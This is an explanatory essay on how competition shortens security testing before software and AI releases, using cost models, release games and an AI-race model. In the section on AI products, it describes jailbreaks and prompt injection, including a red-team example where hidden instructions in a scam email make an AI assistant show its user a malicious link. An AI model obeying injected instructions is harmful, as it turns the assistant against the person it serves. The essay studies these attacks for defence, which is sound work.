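# Competitive pressure and the time given to security testing before software releases

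## What security testing before a release consists of, and who decides when it ends

Companies that sell software look for security flaws before they release a product, and they keep finding and repairing flaws for years afterwards. Releasing earlier brings in customers sooner but leaves more of the flaws for outsiders to find. Competition adds pressure to release early, because customers who tire of waiting can buy from someone else. Browser makers faced this pressure in the 1990s, and developers of conversational AI systems have faced it since ChatGPT's success led several of them to race to release their own products.

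A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not permit, such as handing over another customer's files. *Security testing* is the search, by people or tools, for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse a product. A *patch* is a repair the vendor sends out after release. The *test window* is the calendar time between the day testers get a near-final product and the day it ships. *Tester-hours* are the hours of work testers do in that window.

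Security testing does not find every flaw, so it ends when somebody decides that it should. *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software* (Black, Guttman and Okun, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls exhaustive testing intractable for all but the simplest programs. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), which describes how Microsoft built security work into each stage of development, also rules out finding every remaining vulnerability before release.

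### Testing ordinary software, step by step

Security testing starts before there is a program to run. In *threat modelling*, a form of design review, the team lists what the software has to protect, works out how an attacker could reach it, and chooses a defence against each serious threat. This catches design mistakes, such as a function that never checks whether the user has permission to call it. It can also identify short sections of code, typically under 100 lines according to Black and colleagues, that are risky enough for a person to read closely. Microsoft's security team ranked threat modelling above every other step, though this was based on opinion rather than measurement. Bug counts understate its value because much of that value comes from preventing bugs.

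Once there is code, *static analysis* tools can check it without running it. They are good at finding familiar flaws, such as a program that writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there, or a web form that lets an attacker send commands to the database. A company can scan the whole product every night. The tools are worse at finding flaws in how users log in, errors in who may see what, and badly used encryption. They also raise false alarms, which somebody has to sort through.

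*Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Only a tiny fraction of inputs cause trouble, but when one does, the developers usually have the exact input that broke the program, which is more useful than a warning. A fuzzer that watches for crashes will not detect a program that shows one customer another customer's bills without crashing. Purely random inputs also tend not to reach the deeper code. A date field, to take an example from Black and colleagues, rejects nearly all of them, and a fuzzer that gets past such checks can take far more time and expertise to set up.

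Fuzzing has no natural end either, because it may find more the longer it runs. Lipner and Howard describe Microsoft settling for an "affordable level". The best reason to fuzz before release is that attackers can run the same tools once the software is out.

In *penetration testing*, people act as attackers and try to get around the product's defences with whatever tools and experience they have. They can notice problems that a scanner would miss. According to Lipner and Howard, Microsoft used penetration testing near the end of development mainly to gauge whether the software was ready. If the testers found many problems, the earlier steps had failed, and the right response was to redo those steps as well as fix the problems found. Teams are probably reluctant to do that a month before a launch.

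In a *beta release*, outside users get a version with all its functions in place. They run it on machines and in ways the developers did not think of, so they are good at finding what breaks. Few of them are hunting for vulnerabilities. For security, much of the value of a beta period is the time it gives the company's own staff. Microsoft used it for a "security push", a concentrated round of code review and testing that also covered old code from earlier versions. (The steps overlap, then, and at Microsoft the final penetration test came after the beta had begun.)

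### The two layers of an AI product

Black and colleagues say that machine-learning code needs specialised testing in addition to these steps. A conversational AI product consists of a model and a good deal of ordinary software around it, including user accounts, databases, and plug-ins that let the model fetch web pages or send messages. The ordinary software needs every step described above. The model's behaviour comes from training, so there is no line of code that a scanner could flag as the cause of a bad answer.

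In this second layer, testers look for *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that make a model give what its safeguards should refuse, and for *prompt injection*, in which an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. They also run *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Much of this work is *red teaming*, in which people or programs play the attacker. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes a definition of red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system" and objects that this is strikingly vague, since a company can satisfy it without settling which risks the team looks for or at what stage.

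Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, give an example that shows why both layers, the model and the software around it, need testing. A scammer sends a user an email containing hidden instructions. An AI assistant summarising the email follows those instructions and shows the user a malicious link. The attack works partly because language models often struggle to tell instructions from data, and partly because the product passes a stranger's text to the model and shows the user whatever comes back. A team that tests only one layer can miss this. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the same point and recommends using findings from each layer to choose tests for the other.

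Testing a model once does not cover the products that companies build on it, because the same model can help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and a failure in the second job is much worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that larger models can be open to attacks that smaller ones cannot interpret, and that standard benchmarks only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. Testers of a more capable model therefore spend part of the testing period inventing tests. The Microsoft team only finds problems and leaves the fixing to the product teams, so a useful testing period also has to include time for repairs and retesting.

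Some testers, called *external evaluators*, come from outside the developer. Examples are METR, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The developer uses a *system card* to report how it tested a model and what it found.

How a developer can fix a flaw after release depends on how people get the model. A *hosted model* runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can change it at any time. Users download an *open-weight model*, and nobody can recall those copies, so the developer can publish a better version and hope that people switch.

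### "Safety testing" and security testing

Companies and newspapers call much of this work "safety testing", which makes their claims hard to compare. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent. It defines safety as avoiding unintended harm, such as wrong medical advice that a patient relies on, and security as withstanding deliberate attack. The paper also notes that others don't make this distinction, and that the International AI Safety Report counts malicious use under safety.

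Microsoft's red team instead sorts failures by the kind of damage, filing stolen data under security and hateful or illegal content under safety, whoever caused it. A jailbreak that produces illegal content can therefore correctly be called a security failure, as Lin and colleagues would classify it, because somebody attacked the system, or a safety failure, as Bullwinkel and colleagues would, because the content is harmful. Security and safety work also depend on each other. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that security is often a precondition of safety, since even a good safeguard doesn't help if an attacker can switch it off.

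Security testing, as defined above, includes tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection and dangerous capabilities, because all of them concern misuse. It excludes tests for bias or accidental factual errors. If a newspaper reports that a developer cut its "safety testing" by half, the developer could have cut any of these tests, so the report alone doesn't show that security testing was reduced.

### Four meanings of less testing time

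The word "time" causes trouble of its own. A company that gives testing less time may have done any of the following:

- cut the number of calendar days in the test window;
- cut the tester-hours;
- given testers shallower access to the product;
- had them test an earlier version than the one it shipped.

The calendar time for testing can shrink without reducing the hours of work. Suppose a company gave five testers four weeks with its last product and gives ten testers two weeks with the next one. At 40 hours a week, each team works 800 hours, so it would be wrong to say that the next product gets half the testing. The shorter schedule may still have a drawback, because if a flaw turns up on the ninth working day, only one day is left to repair it and test the repair.

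Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time and depth of access separately. They argue that outside evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems, because they cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. Evaluators of AI models have often had only days. The authors base this judgement on published evaluations and the research literature, not on a count of flaws missed in short evaluations. They also assume that the number of staff stays constant, so that more days always mean more expert hours. That assumption does not hold for the invented company above.

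The shallowest access lets evaluators send the model questions and read its answers. Deeper access lets them retrain the model on their own data or inspect its internal activity, and either can reveal abilities that questioning misses. A month of testing with shallow access may be less useful than a week with deeper access, though nobody seems to have measured how the two compare.

A model may change a good deal in the weeks before release, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the version evaluators receive may differ too much from the one the public gets. Testing a more finished version means starting later, which leaves hardly any time for the tests.

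### The release gate

A *release gate* is a check that a product must pass before it ships, and someone has the authority to block the release if it fails. Microsoft's gate was the Final Security Review. Lipner and Howard write that a central team, independent of the developers, ran it two to six months before the software was complete. Microsoft's *Phase 5*, the release chapter of the company's guidance as of 2012, allows a few days to six weeks for the review and advises teams to plan it four to six weeks before release.

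Under Microsoft's guidance, no product could pass with a known vulnerability, even one of low severity, but the guidance also allowed exceptions. A product could pass outright or with a list of unmet requirements to be fixed in the next release. If the security advisor and the product team could not agree on a list, the advisor had to withhold approval, and the product could not ship. The team could then fix what it was able to or appeal to higher management. If it appealed, the two sides wrote a joint report for the executive who ran the business unit and the executive responsible for security, and an executive could overrule the advisor. Microsoft observes that a team that appeals typically has a "business justification".

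OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The committee can, at least formally, delay a release until safety concerns are resolved (OpenAI, 2025).

In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its safety framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model may move from research to employee use and another before outside customers get it. The advisory group and the board committee "may" look at the results, which leaves open how often they do. The company acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

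### Where the pressure comes from

The *cost of delay* is the money a vendor loses for each week it does not ship, including sales lost to rivals. A monopolist also bears this cost, since it pays its staff and forgoes revenue while it waits. *Competitive pressure* is the part of the cost of delay that exists because a rival may ship first or already has.

Competitive pressure to release takes several forms. A company that wants to be first has to guess when its rival will release. A company whose rival has already released loses customers while it tests. It may also argue that one more risky product adds little to the danger once a similar one is out. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. A company that needs to raise money has reason to launch before the funding round closes, whatever its customers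 are doing. In a large contract, the buyer sets the deadline, and a vendor that misses it may lose the whole sale. But the buyer can also demand proof of testing before it signs, in which case a vendor that skipped the testing loses the sale.

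## When it pays a vendor to stop testing and repair the product later

Every week of testing costs a vendor money, and so does every flaw that turns up after release. In 1980 two reliability researchers, Kazuhira Okumoto and Amrit Goel, combined these costs in a formula for the best time to stop testing. The formula treats all flaws alike and doesn't account for attackers, which is a serious gap for security. It is still a good starting point because it shows how far a change in one cost can move a release date.

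### The release-time model

Suppose a product contains a number of flaws, a, when testing starts, and testers find them at a rate proportional to the number that remain. They find many in the first weeks and fewer later on. By week T they have found

a(1 − e^(−bT))

flaws, where b measures how fast they work. If b is 0.1, they find roughly a tenth of the remaining flaws each week. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, use the same assumption and describe it as widely supported in later models.

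A fix costs the vendor c1 before release and c2 after it, and each week of delay costs c3. A late fix usually costs more, because the vendor has to build a patch, send it out and deal with complaints. If every missed flaw eventually surfaces, the total cost of stopping in week T is

c1 × a(1 − e^(−bT)) + c2 × a e^(−bT) + c3 × T

At week T the testers are finding ab e^(−bT) flaws a week, and each one saves the vendor c2 − c1. Testing pays for as long as this saving exceeds c3, so the best moment to stop is when the two are equal:

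ab(c2 − c1) e^(−bT) = c3

Solving for T gives the best stopping time:

T* = (1/b) ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3)

The number of flaws still in the product at that moment is

c3/(b(c2 − c1))

If c3 is larger than ab(c2 − c1), even the first week of testing costs more than it saves, so a vendor that follows the formula ships immediately.

Suppose a product has 100 flaws and b = 0.1. Fixing a flaw costs 1 before release and 11 afterwards, and each week of delay costs 10 (in, say, thousands of dollars). Each flaw that testers catch therefore saves 10. In the 23rd week they find about 1.05 flaws and save 10.5, slightly more than the week costs. In the 24th they would find about 0.95 and save only 9.5, so the vendor stops testing after about 23 weeks and ships the product with about 10 flaws.

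If a rival is about to release a similar product and the cost of delay rises to 40 a week, the vendor does best to stop testing after about 9 weeks and ship with 40 flaws, at a total cost of about 870. Testing for the original 23 weeks would bring the total to about 1,120, slightly more than shipping without any testing.

| Case | c2 | c3 | Weeks of testing | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 11 | 10 | 23 | 10 |
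| Delay costs more | 11 | 40 | 9 | 40 |
| Repair after release is cheaper | 6 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| Testers work twice as fast (b = 0.2) | 11 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Product starts with 200 flaws | 11 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Faster testers shorten the test window by a third and still halve the number of flaws left, although paying for extra testers raises c3 and offsets some of the gain. A vendor whose code starts with more flaws tests for longer but ships with the same number, because a does not appear in the last formula. This holds only if the vendor knows how many flaws it started with. A vendor that assumed 100 when there were 200 would stop testing at 23 weeks and ship with 20.

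August and Niculescu place the 1980 model among those that minimise cost but leave out demand for the software. Later authors added the sales a vendor loses by releasing late, which is how c3 comes to include competitive pressure. A constant weekly loss represents that pressure crudely, since a vendor may lose many customers in a single week when a rival launches.

In August and Niculescu's model, the vendor's staff look for bugs until release, and after that users' machines report them at a rate that grows with the number of users. Mozilla, for example, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010, and in 2002 Microsoft's chief executive credited error reporting with helping the company address 29 percent of the errors covered by a Windows XP update. Such reports are a reason to release early, though August and Niculescu also find cases in which more reporting makes it better to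 wait.

Users' help in finding bugs after release is much less useful for security. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, observes that ordinary bugs often cause obvious failures in normal use, whereas people seldom trigger a vulnerability by accident and usually have to look for it.

### Why a large market favours early release

A software company can write one patch and copy it at almost no cost, while a carmaker that discovers a faulty brake has to pay to repair every car. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models the release decision around this difference. If a patch costs $500,000 to write and test, it costs $500 per customer for a product with a thousand customers and five cents per customer for one with ten million. The paper shows that a vendor in a larger market therefore has reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch them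 later. For physical goods, market size does not affect the quality the seller provides.

The Okumoto-Goel formula gives much the same contrast. If the market grows fourfold, a week of delay costs 40 instead of 10. The software vendor still pays 11 for each late fix, and it cuts its testing from 23 weeks to 9. For a manufacturer that has to repair every unit, the cost of a late fix also rises fourfold, to 44. The manufacturer tests for about 24 weeks and leaves about 9 flaws, so the larger market hardly changes its decision.

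Arora and colleagues also find, more surprisingly, that a software monopolist ships later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Market size probably explains this. A monopolist charges a high price and sells to fewer people than it could serve, which gives it less reason to ship early. Its customers also lose the use of the product while they wait, and the monopolist has no reason to count the part of that loss it could never have charged them for.

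If this is right, a competitor that pushes the monopolist to release sooner may do some good. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second firm and found that the firm with the more valuable product enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs and more patching afterwards. But these results are about bugs in general. A bug that crashes a spreadsheet mostly wastes its user's time, and waiting several months for the program could easily be worse. Waiting is much less likely to be the greater harm when a vulnerability lets a thief into a hospital's records.

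### Software on the vendor's own servers

Many vendors now run their software themselves and let customers use it over the internet. In Choudhary and Zhang's model (*Patching the Cloud*, 2015), such a vendor releases earlier, with more defects, and patches a smaller share of them than a vendor whose customers run the software, although it bears more of the harm that defects cause. The vendor that runs its own software also makes more profit. Even so, it may leave fewer defects after patching than would be socially efficient, so this model, too, gives no general reason to think that vendors ship too soon.

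In the simpler formula, hosting lowers c2 because the vendor can install a repair for everyone at once, which makes late fixes cheaper. It also raises c2 because the vendor bears more of the damage. Lowering c2 from 11 to 6 cut the testing time from 23 weeks to 16. Choudhary and Zhang's result suggests that, on balance, hosting favours early release.

A hosted AI model resembles this kind of software, and quick repair weakens the case for long testing before release. But a repair cannot undo damage already done. If a prompt injection has leaked a customer's files, a new filter does not make them private again, and someone who has used a jailbreak to get instructions for a weapon keeps the instructions. For flaws like these, c2 remains high however fast the developer can change the model.

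A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, which makes repair after release difficult. If a missed flaw costs 101 instead of 11, the best choice under the formula is 46 weeks of testing, which leaves one flaw. But this is the developer's best choice only if the developer pays the 101. If other people suffer the harm and the developer doesn't have to compensate them, its own c2 may be lower than c1, and then it has no reason under the formula to test at all. It would have to be motivated by concern for its reputation or for the people who might get hurt. So developers may gain least from testing the products that most need it before release. This extends reasoning about ordinary software, as Choudhary and Zhang did not model AI.

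### One flaw is enough for an attacker

The vendor in the Okumoto-Goel model wants to know how many flaws remain, whereas an attacker only wants to find one. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, illustrates the difference with two invented characters, Paddy, who wants to break into the British Army's computers, and Brian, who has to stop him by finding the flaws first. The software has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy can spend 1,000 hours a year searching. Brian has the source code and dozens of experts, and benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

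With a million bugs to find, a person finds one every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson mistakenly writes that Brian finds 100,000, which would give him a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's. At one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian's ten million hours yield only 10,000 bugs. He therefore has about a 1 percent chance of having found Paddy's bug, despite working ten thousand times as many hours, which makes Anderson's point stronger.

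Anderson considers some possible solutions. If only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers or a black market to trade in. A better compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, might remove a whole class of flaws. The vendor could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly, but Anderson doubts that vendors will, because it would make work harder for application developers.

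The argument also depends on different people finding different bugs. If some flaws are so obvious that everyone finds them first, Brian does better than calculated, and even a short period of testing before release is quite valuable.

In the worked example, a vendor under pressure shipped with 40 flaws instead of 10. If an attacker searches at a hundredth of the testers' speed and nobody repairs any flaws, he would need, on average, about 100 weeks to find the first of 10 flaws and about 25 weeks to find the first of 40.

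### Whether finding flaws uses them up

Both the formula and the case for patching assume that each repair leaves one fewer flaw for an attacker to find. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, removing a few makes no difference. Rescorla tested this assumption with data on published vulnerabilities, using Goel and Okumoto's curve as his model.

He used a US government index of vulnerabilities to look for signs that discoveries slow down as a program ages. He found no significant decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear fall. When he pooled all the vulnerabilities, which biases the result towards a decline, the number left to find halved about every two and a half years at best, and he could not rule out that it stayed the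 same.

A half-life of two and a half years corresponds to a b of about 0.005 a week, a twentieth of the value in the worked example. At that rate, the first week of testing would find about half a flaw and save about 5, at a cost of 10, so testing would not be worthwhile. Rescorla's data don't justify skipping testing, however, because they describe how fast people found flaws in products already on sale. A company's own testers have the source code and work full time, so they ought to be quicker, at least with the easy flaws.

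Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, reached a different answer. They studied OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They traced each vulnerability through the source code to see when it had first appeared, and counted reports of those already present in the version of May 1998. These reports fell from 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study period to 28 in the second. They estimated that people had found 67.6 percent of these old flaws by the end. The number left to find was therefore falling, but slowly, since half of the old flaws that people found had lasted at least 2.6 years.

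Ozment and Schechter attribute some of the disagreement to Rescorla's data, which often left out older versions that contained a flaw. This may not explain much, because Rescorla knew about the problem and argued that it would make the supply of flaws seem to shrink faster, the opposite of what he found. The choice of software could matter more, since a team that searches for flaws as hard as OpenBSD's should run out of them sooner.

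Neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Reports may fall because few flaws remain or because the people looking for them have moved on to something newer. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that in two open-source projects, Mozilla and Apache Tomcat, the number of people committing vulnerability fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. The number of fixes may therefore depend partly on how many people are available to make them.

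Longer records favour Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox browser for nine, and concluded that both became more secure. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors, so each release can add new flaws even as the number of old ones falls.

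The release formula also depends on the exact shape of the decline. Ozment and Schechter tried seven models on their data, and the exponential ones, the family that includes the Okumoto-Goel curve, did not fit. Only a logarithmic model, in which discoveries decline more slowly, fit acceptably. The formula is useful for showing whether a change in costs moves the release date earlier or later, but a vendor should not use it to choose the date itself.

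### A patch also tells attackers where to look

A vendor can repair a flaw privately before release, but a repair after release usually reveals that the flaw existed. Rescorla thought this disclosure could do more harm than good. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it and the vendor publishes a patch, attackers learn of the flaw and use it against everyone who has not yet installed the patch. If she keeps quiet, the flaw does harm only if an attacker finds it independently, though in that case there is also a period of secret attacks before the public ones.

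If public attacks cause 100 units of damage and secret attacks cause 20 more, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only when the chance that an attacker would otherwise have found it is above 100/120, or 83 percent. The real chance is far lower if flaws are so numerous that two people seldom find the same one.

Rescorla was arguing against routinely publishing flaws, and he noted that his calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it. A vendor that tests before release can do this, because no customer has the flawed version yet. His argument therefore supports finding flaws earlier rather than relying on patches.

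Attackers also seem to have become much faster at turning patches into attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* (2026), Kevin Jones, security chief at the drug company Bayer, said firms used to allow seven to ten days to test and install a patch for a flaw not known to be under attack. Attackers needed about that long to identify the flaw from the patch and build an attack. His suppliers now tell him attackers may need as little as six hours and 40 minutes.

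That figure is second-hand and comes without a count of the flaws behind it, so it can't be treated as a measured average. In the same article, Michael Price of VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, said more cautiously that attackers typically exploit a small number of flaws within 24 hours of publication. Even that is a problem for a vendor that plans to repair later, because a customer that needs a week to check a patch is exposed for most of that week, however quickly the vendor wrote it. India's computer emergency team now expects organisations to patch internet-facing flaws within 12 hours if attackers are already using them. A vendor that hosts its own software has an advantage because it can install the repair everywhere before disclosing the flaw.

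Faster attacks give a vendor reason to test for longer only if the vendor bears the extra losses they cause. In the worked example, if faster attacks raised the vendor's cost of a missed flaw (c2) from 11 to 21, the best test window would grow from 23 weeks to 30. If customers absorb the extra loss instead, c2 stays at 11 and the release date does not change.

### Losses that fall on other people

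Anderson expects trouble wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails. He cites disputes over cash machine withdrawals, in which American banks had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer and was almost impossible to meet, so banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

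Some software release models include the damage from failures. For example, *Software release policies with gain in reliability justifying the costs* adds a risk cost of failure to the cost of removing errors. Whether a real vendor counts that cost depends on who pays it, and liability law and contracts can change who pays.

The worked example shows what difference this makes and helps reconcile Anderson's pessimism with the finding that a monopolist tests for too long. The vendor in the starting case tests for 23 weeks and leaves 10 flaws. Suppose each missed flaw also costs users 90, and each week of waiting costs them 40. When everyone's costs are counted, c2 is 101 and c3 is 50, and the best choice is about 30 weeks of testing, with 5 flaws left, so the vendor stops too soon. If each missed flaw costs users only 20, the best choice is about 18 weeks, with 17 flaws left, so the vendor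 tests for too long.

Whether competitive pressure does harm depends on how much damage the remaining flaws can do compared with what people lose by waiting. For most bugs, either could be greater. Vendors are more likely to stop testing too soon when the remaining flaws are vulnerabilities, partly because some of the victims are not their customers. For example, attackers use hijacked computers to flood other people's websites with traffic. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that a user who would happily pay $100 to protect his own machine is unlikely to pay even $1 to stop it attacking Amazon.

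A vendor can also lose an enormous amount by delaying a release. An operating system becomes more useful as more people write programs for it, and customers who have bought those programs find it expensive to leave, so the company that gets ahead early may keep the whole market. Anderson says this is the origin of the "Microsoft philosophy" of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considers it perfectly rational behaviour in such a market, though cynics blamed Bill Gates's character.

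### Buyers who cannot see the difference

Customers could still reward careful vendors by paying more for well-tested software if they could identify it. Anderson borrows the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so at first they offer $2,000, but nobody will sell a good car at that price. Once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price drops to $1,000.

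On the day of release, customers can't tell a product that had 23 weeks of testing from one that had 9, much as buyers of used cars can't tell a good car from a bad one. The product tested for longer also arrives 14 weeks later. Customers may find out which was better after a year or two, but by then they may have built a business on the worse one.

The usual remedy is an independent evaluation. Under the Orange Book scheme, the American government tested products that it meant to use itself. Under the later Common Criteria scheme, the vendor chose and paid a commercial laboratory. Anderson points out that this gives the vendor a motive to shop around for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest. A laboratory could in theory lose its licence for being too lenient, but Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and did not find that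 the scheme had worked satisfactorily in any of them.

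## How a rival changes the decision

The release-time formula represents a rival as a fixed weekly loss. But a real rival is also deciding how long to test, and each firm's profit depends on what the other does. Economists use game theory to work out what each side should do in such cases, given the other's likely choice.

### Two firms and one market

Suppose two firms are about to release similar products in a market worth 100. If they ship at the same time, they split it evenly. If one ships first, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Flaws later cost a firm 5 if it tested at length and 20 if it tested briefly. The table shows one firm's profit, and the other faces the same choices.

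| | Rival tests for long | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests for long | 50 − 5 = 45 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| Firm tests briefly | 70 − 20 = 50 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

If its rival tests for a long time, a firm earns 50 by testing briefly and 45 by testing for a long time; if its rival tests briefly, it earns 30 and 25 respectively. Each firm therefore tests briefly whatever it expects the other to do, and both earn 30, although both would have earned 45 if both had tested for a long time. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm gains customers by rushing, because they still release at the same time and split the market.

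Shipping early is worth 20 to a firm whatever its rival does, because it raises the firm's share from 50 to 70 if the rival tests longer, or from 30 to 50 if the rival also ships early. Brief testing adds 15 to the firm's losses from flaws. If it added more than 20, both firms would choose long testing without any agreement. They would also do so if the first firm to ship got only 60 of the market, because a head start would then be worth only 10. As in the release-time formula, only losses that the firm itself bears count.

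### Choosing a date when a rival may ship first

A small literature on *software release games* adds a rival to the Okumoto-Goel formula to study how firms choose a release date. Panlop Zeephongsekul and C. Chiera formulated such a game in 1995. Dohi, Osaki and Teraoka (2000) reworked it to avoid what they called a "fatal problem" in the earlier method.

*The Software Release Games Revised*, by Ito, Dohi and colleagues, models two developers whose products do the same job and go out of date at the same time. Testing and late fixes cost money as in the original formula. A product released at time t succeeds in the market with probability A(t). This probability starts at zero, when the product is full of faults, rises to a peak, and falls back to zero as the product nears the end of its useful life. The developer that ships second can succeed only if the first one has failed.

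If each product has a 60 percent chance of success and success is worth 100, the first to ship expects 60 in sales. The second expects 24, because it gets its 60 percent chance only in the 40 percent of cases where the first product fails. Shipping a day before the rival is therefore worth 36. If a developer were certain to ship in week 20, its rival would ship just before, so the developer would do better to move to week 19. The release dates would keep moving earlier until the product was so unfinished that shipping it first was no better than waiting.

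As a result, neither developer can safely settle on a single release date. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own plan, each picks its date at random from a range. Companies don't choose launch dates at random, but they do keep them secret, and in this model a rival that knew the date could exploit it.

When neither developer can see what the other is doing, the latest date in the range is no later than the one either would choose without a rival. Each developer expects to earn only what it would get by shipping on the earliest date in the range, ahead of its rival, because competition eliminates the profit that more testing would have brought. Ito and colleagues also consider developers that can see each other's releases. If one ships and fails, the other can stop hurrying and ship at its own best time.

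The equations need some caution, because *Nash Equilibrium Strategies Revisited in Software Release Games* (Saito and Dohi, 2020) re-examined the equilibria twenty years later. A bigger concern for security is that A(t) starts low because faults put customers off, but customers cannot see a vulnerability on the day of release. If the remaining faults are mostly vulnerabilities, the chance of success should peak earlier, and the whole range of release dates would probably move earlier too.

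### More rivals, and rivals that know each other's progress

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with much higher stakes, in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

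A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A second number, μ, is how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, skill can change a team's score by up to 10, while dropping every precaution adds only 1, so dropping them seldom changes who wins.

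Start with n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

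se/μ = 1/n

so each team chooses

s = μ/(en)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams set s at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

The paper also solves the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. For μ = 2 and e = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
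|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more, because a team can tell when taking a risk would benefit it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 allows full safety. Something similar could happen with products. A firm six months ahead of its nearest rival can test for an extra month and still ship first, but a firm two weeks ahead can't.

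Both results have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and the importance of skill are low. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if everyone's capability is public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

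The model's results depend heavily on its assumption that there is only one prize and one chance to get things right. The loser's precautions never matter in the model, but attackers can exploit the second chatbot to reach the market as well as the first. A software vendor can also patch its product, and it usually keeps some customers if it ships late. These differences should weaken the pressure on an ordinary vendor, so the percentages are a poor guide to product launches. The effect of a narrow lead is more likely to apply to vendors, because it requires only that coming first is valuable and that testing takes longer than the lead.

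### When rivals can both hold back

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust or sharing technology could reduce enmity and make agreements possible. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examine cooperation more closely in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accept that competition can lead AI companies to invest too little in safety and security, but treat this as a collective action problem that companies can sometimes solve.

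They identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and the two-firm example gives numbers for the first four. Both firms should gain from being careful together (45 each). Both should do worse if they rush together (30 each). A careful firm should not lose too much if the other rushes, though here it drops from 45 to 25. A firm that rushes while the other is careful should gain little (5 here). The fifth condition is trust that the other firm will do its part.

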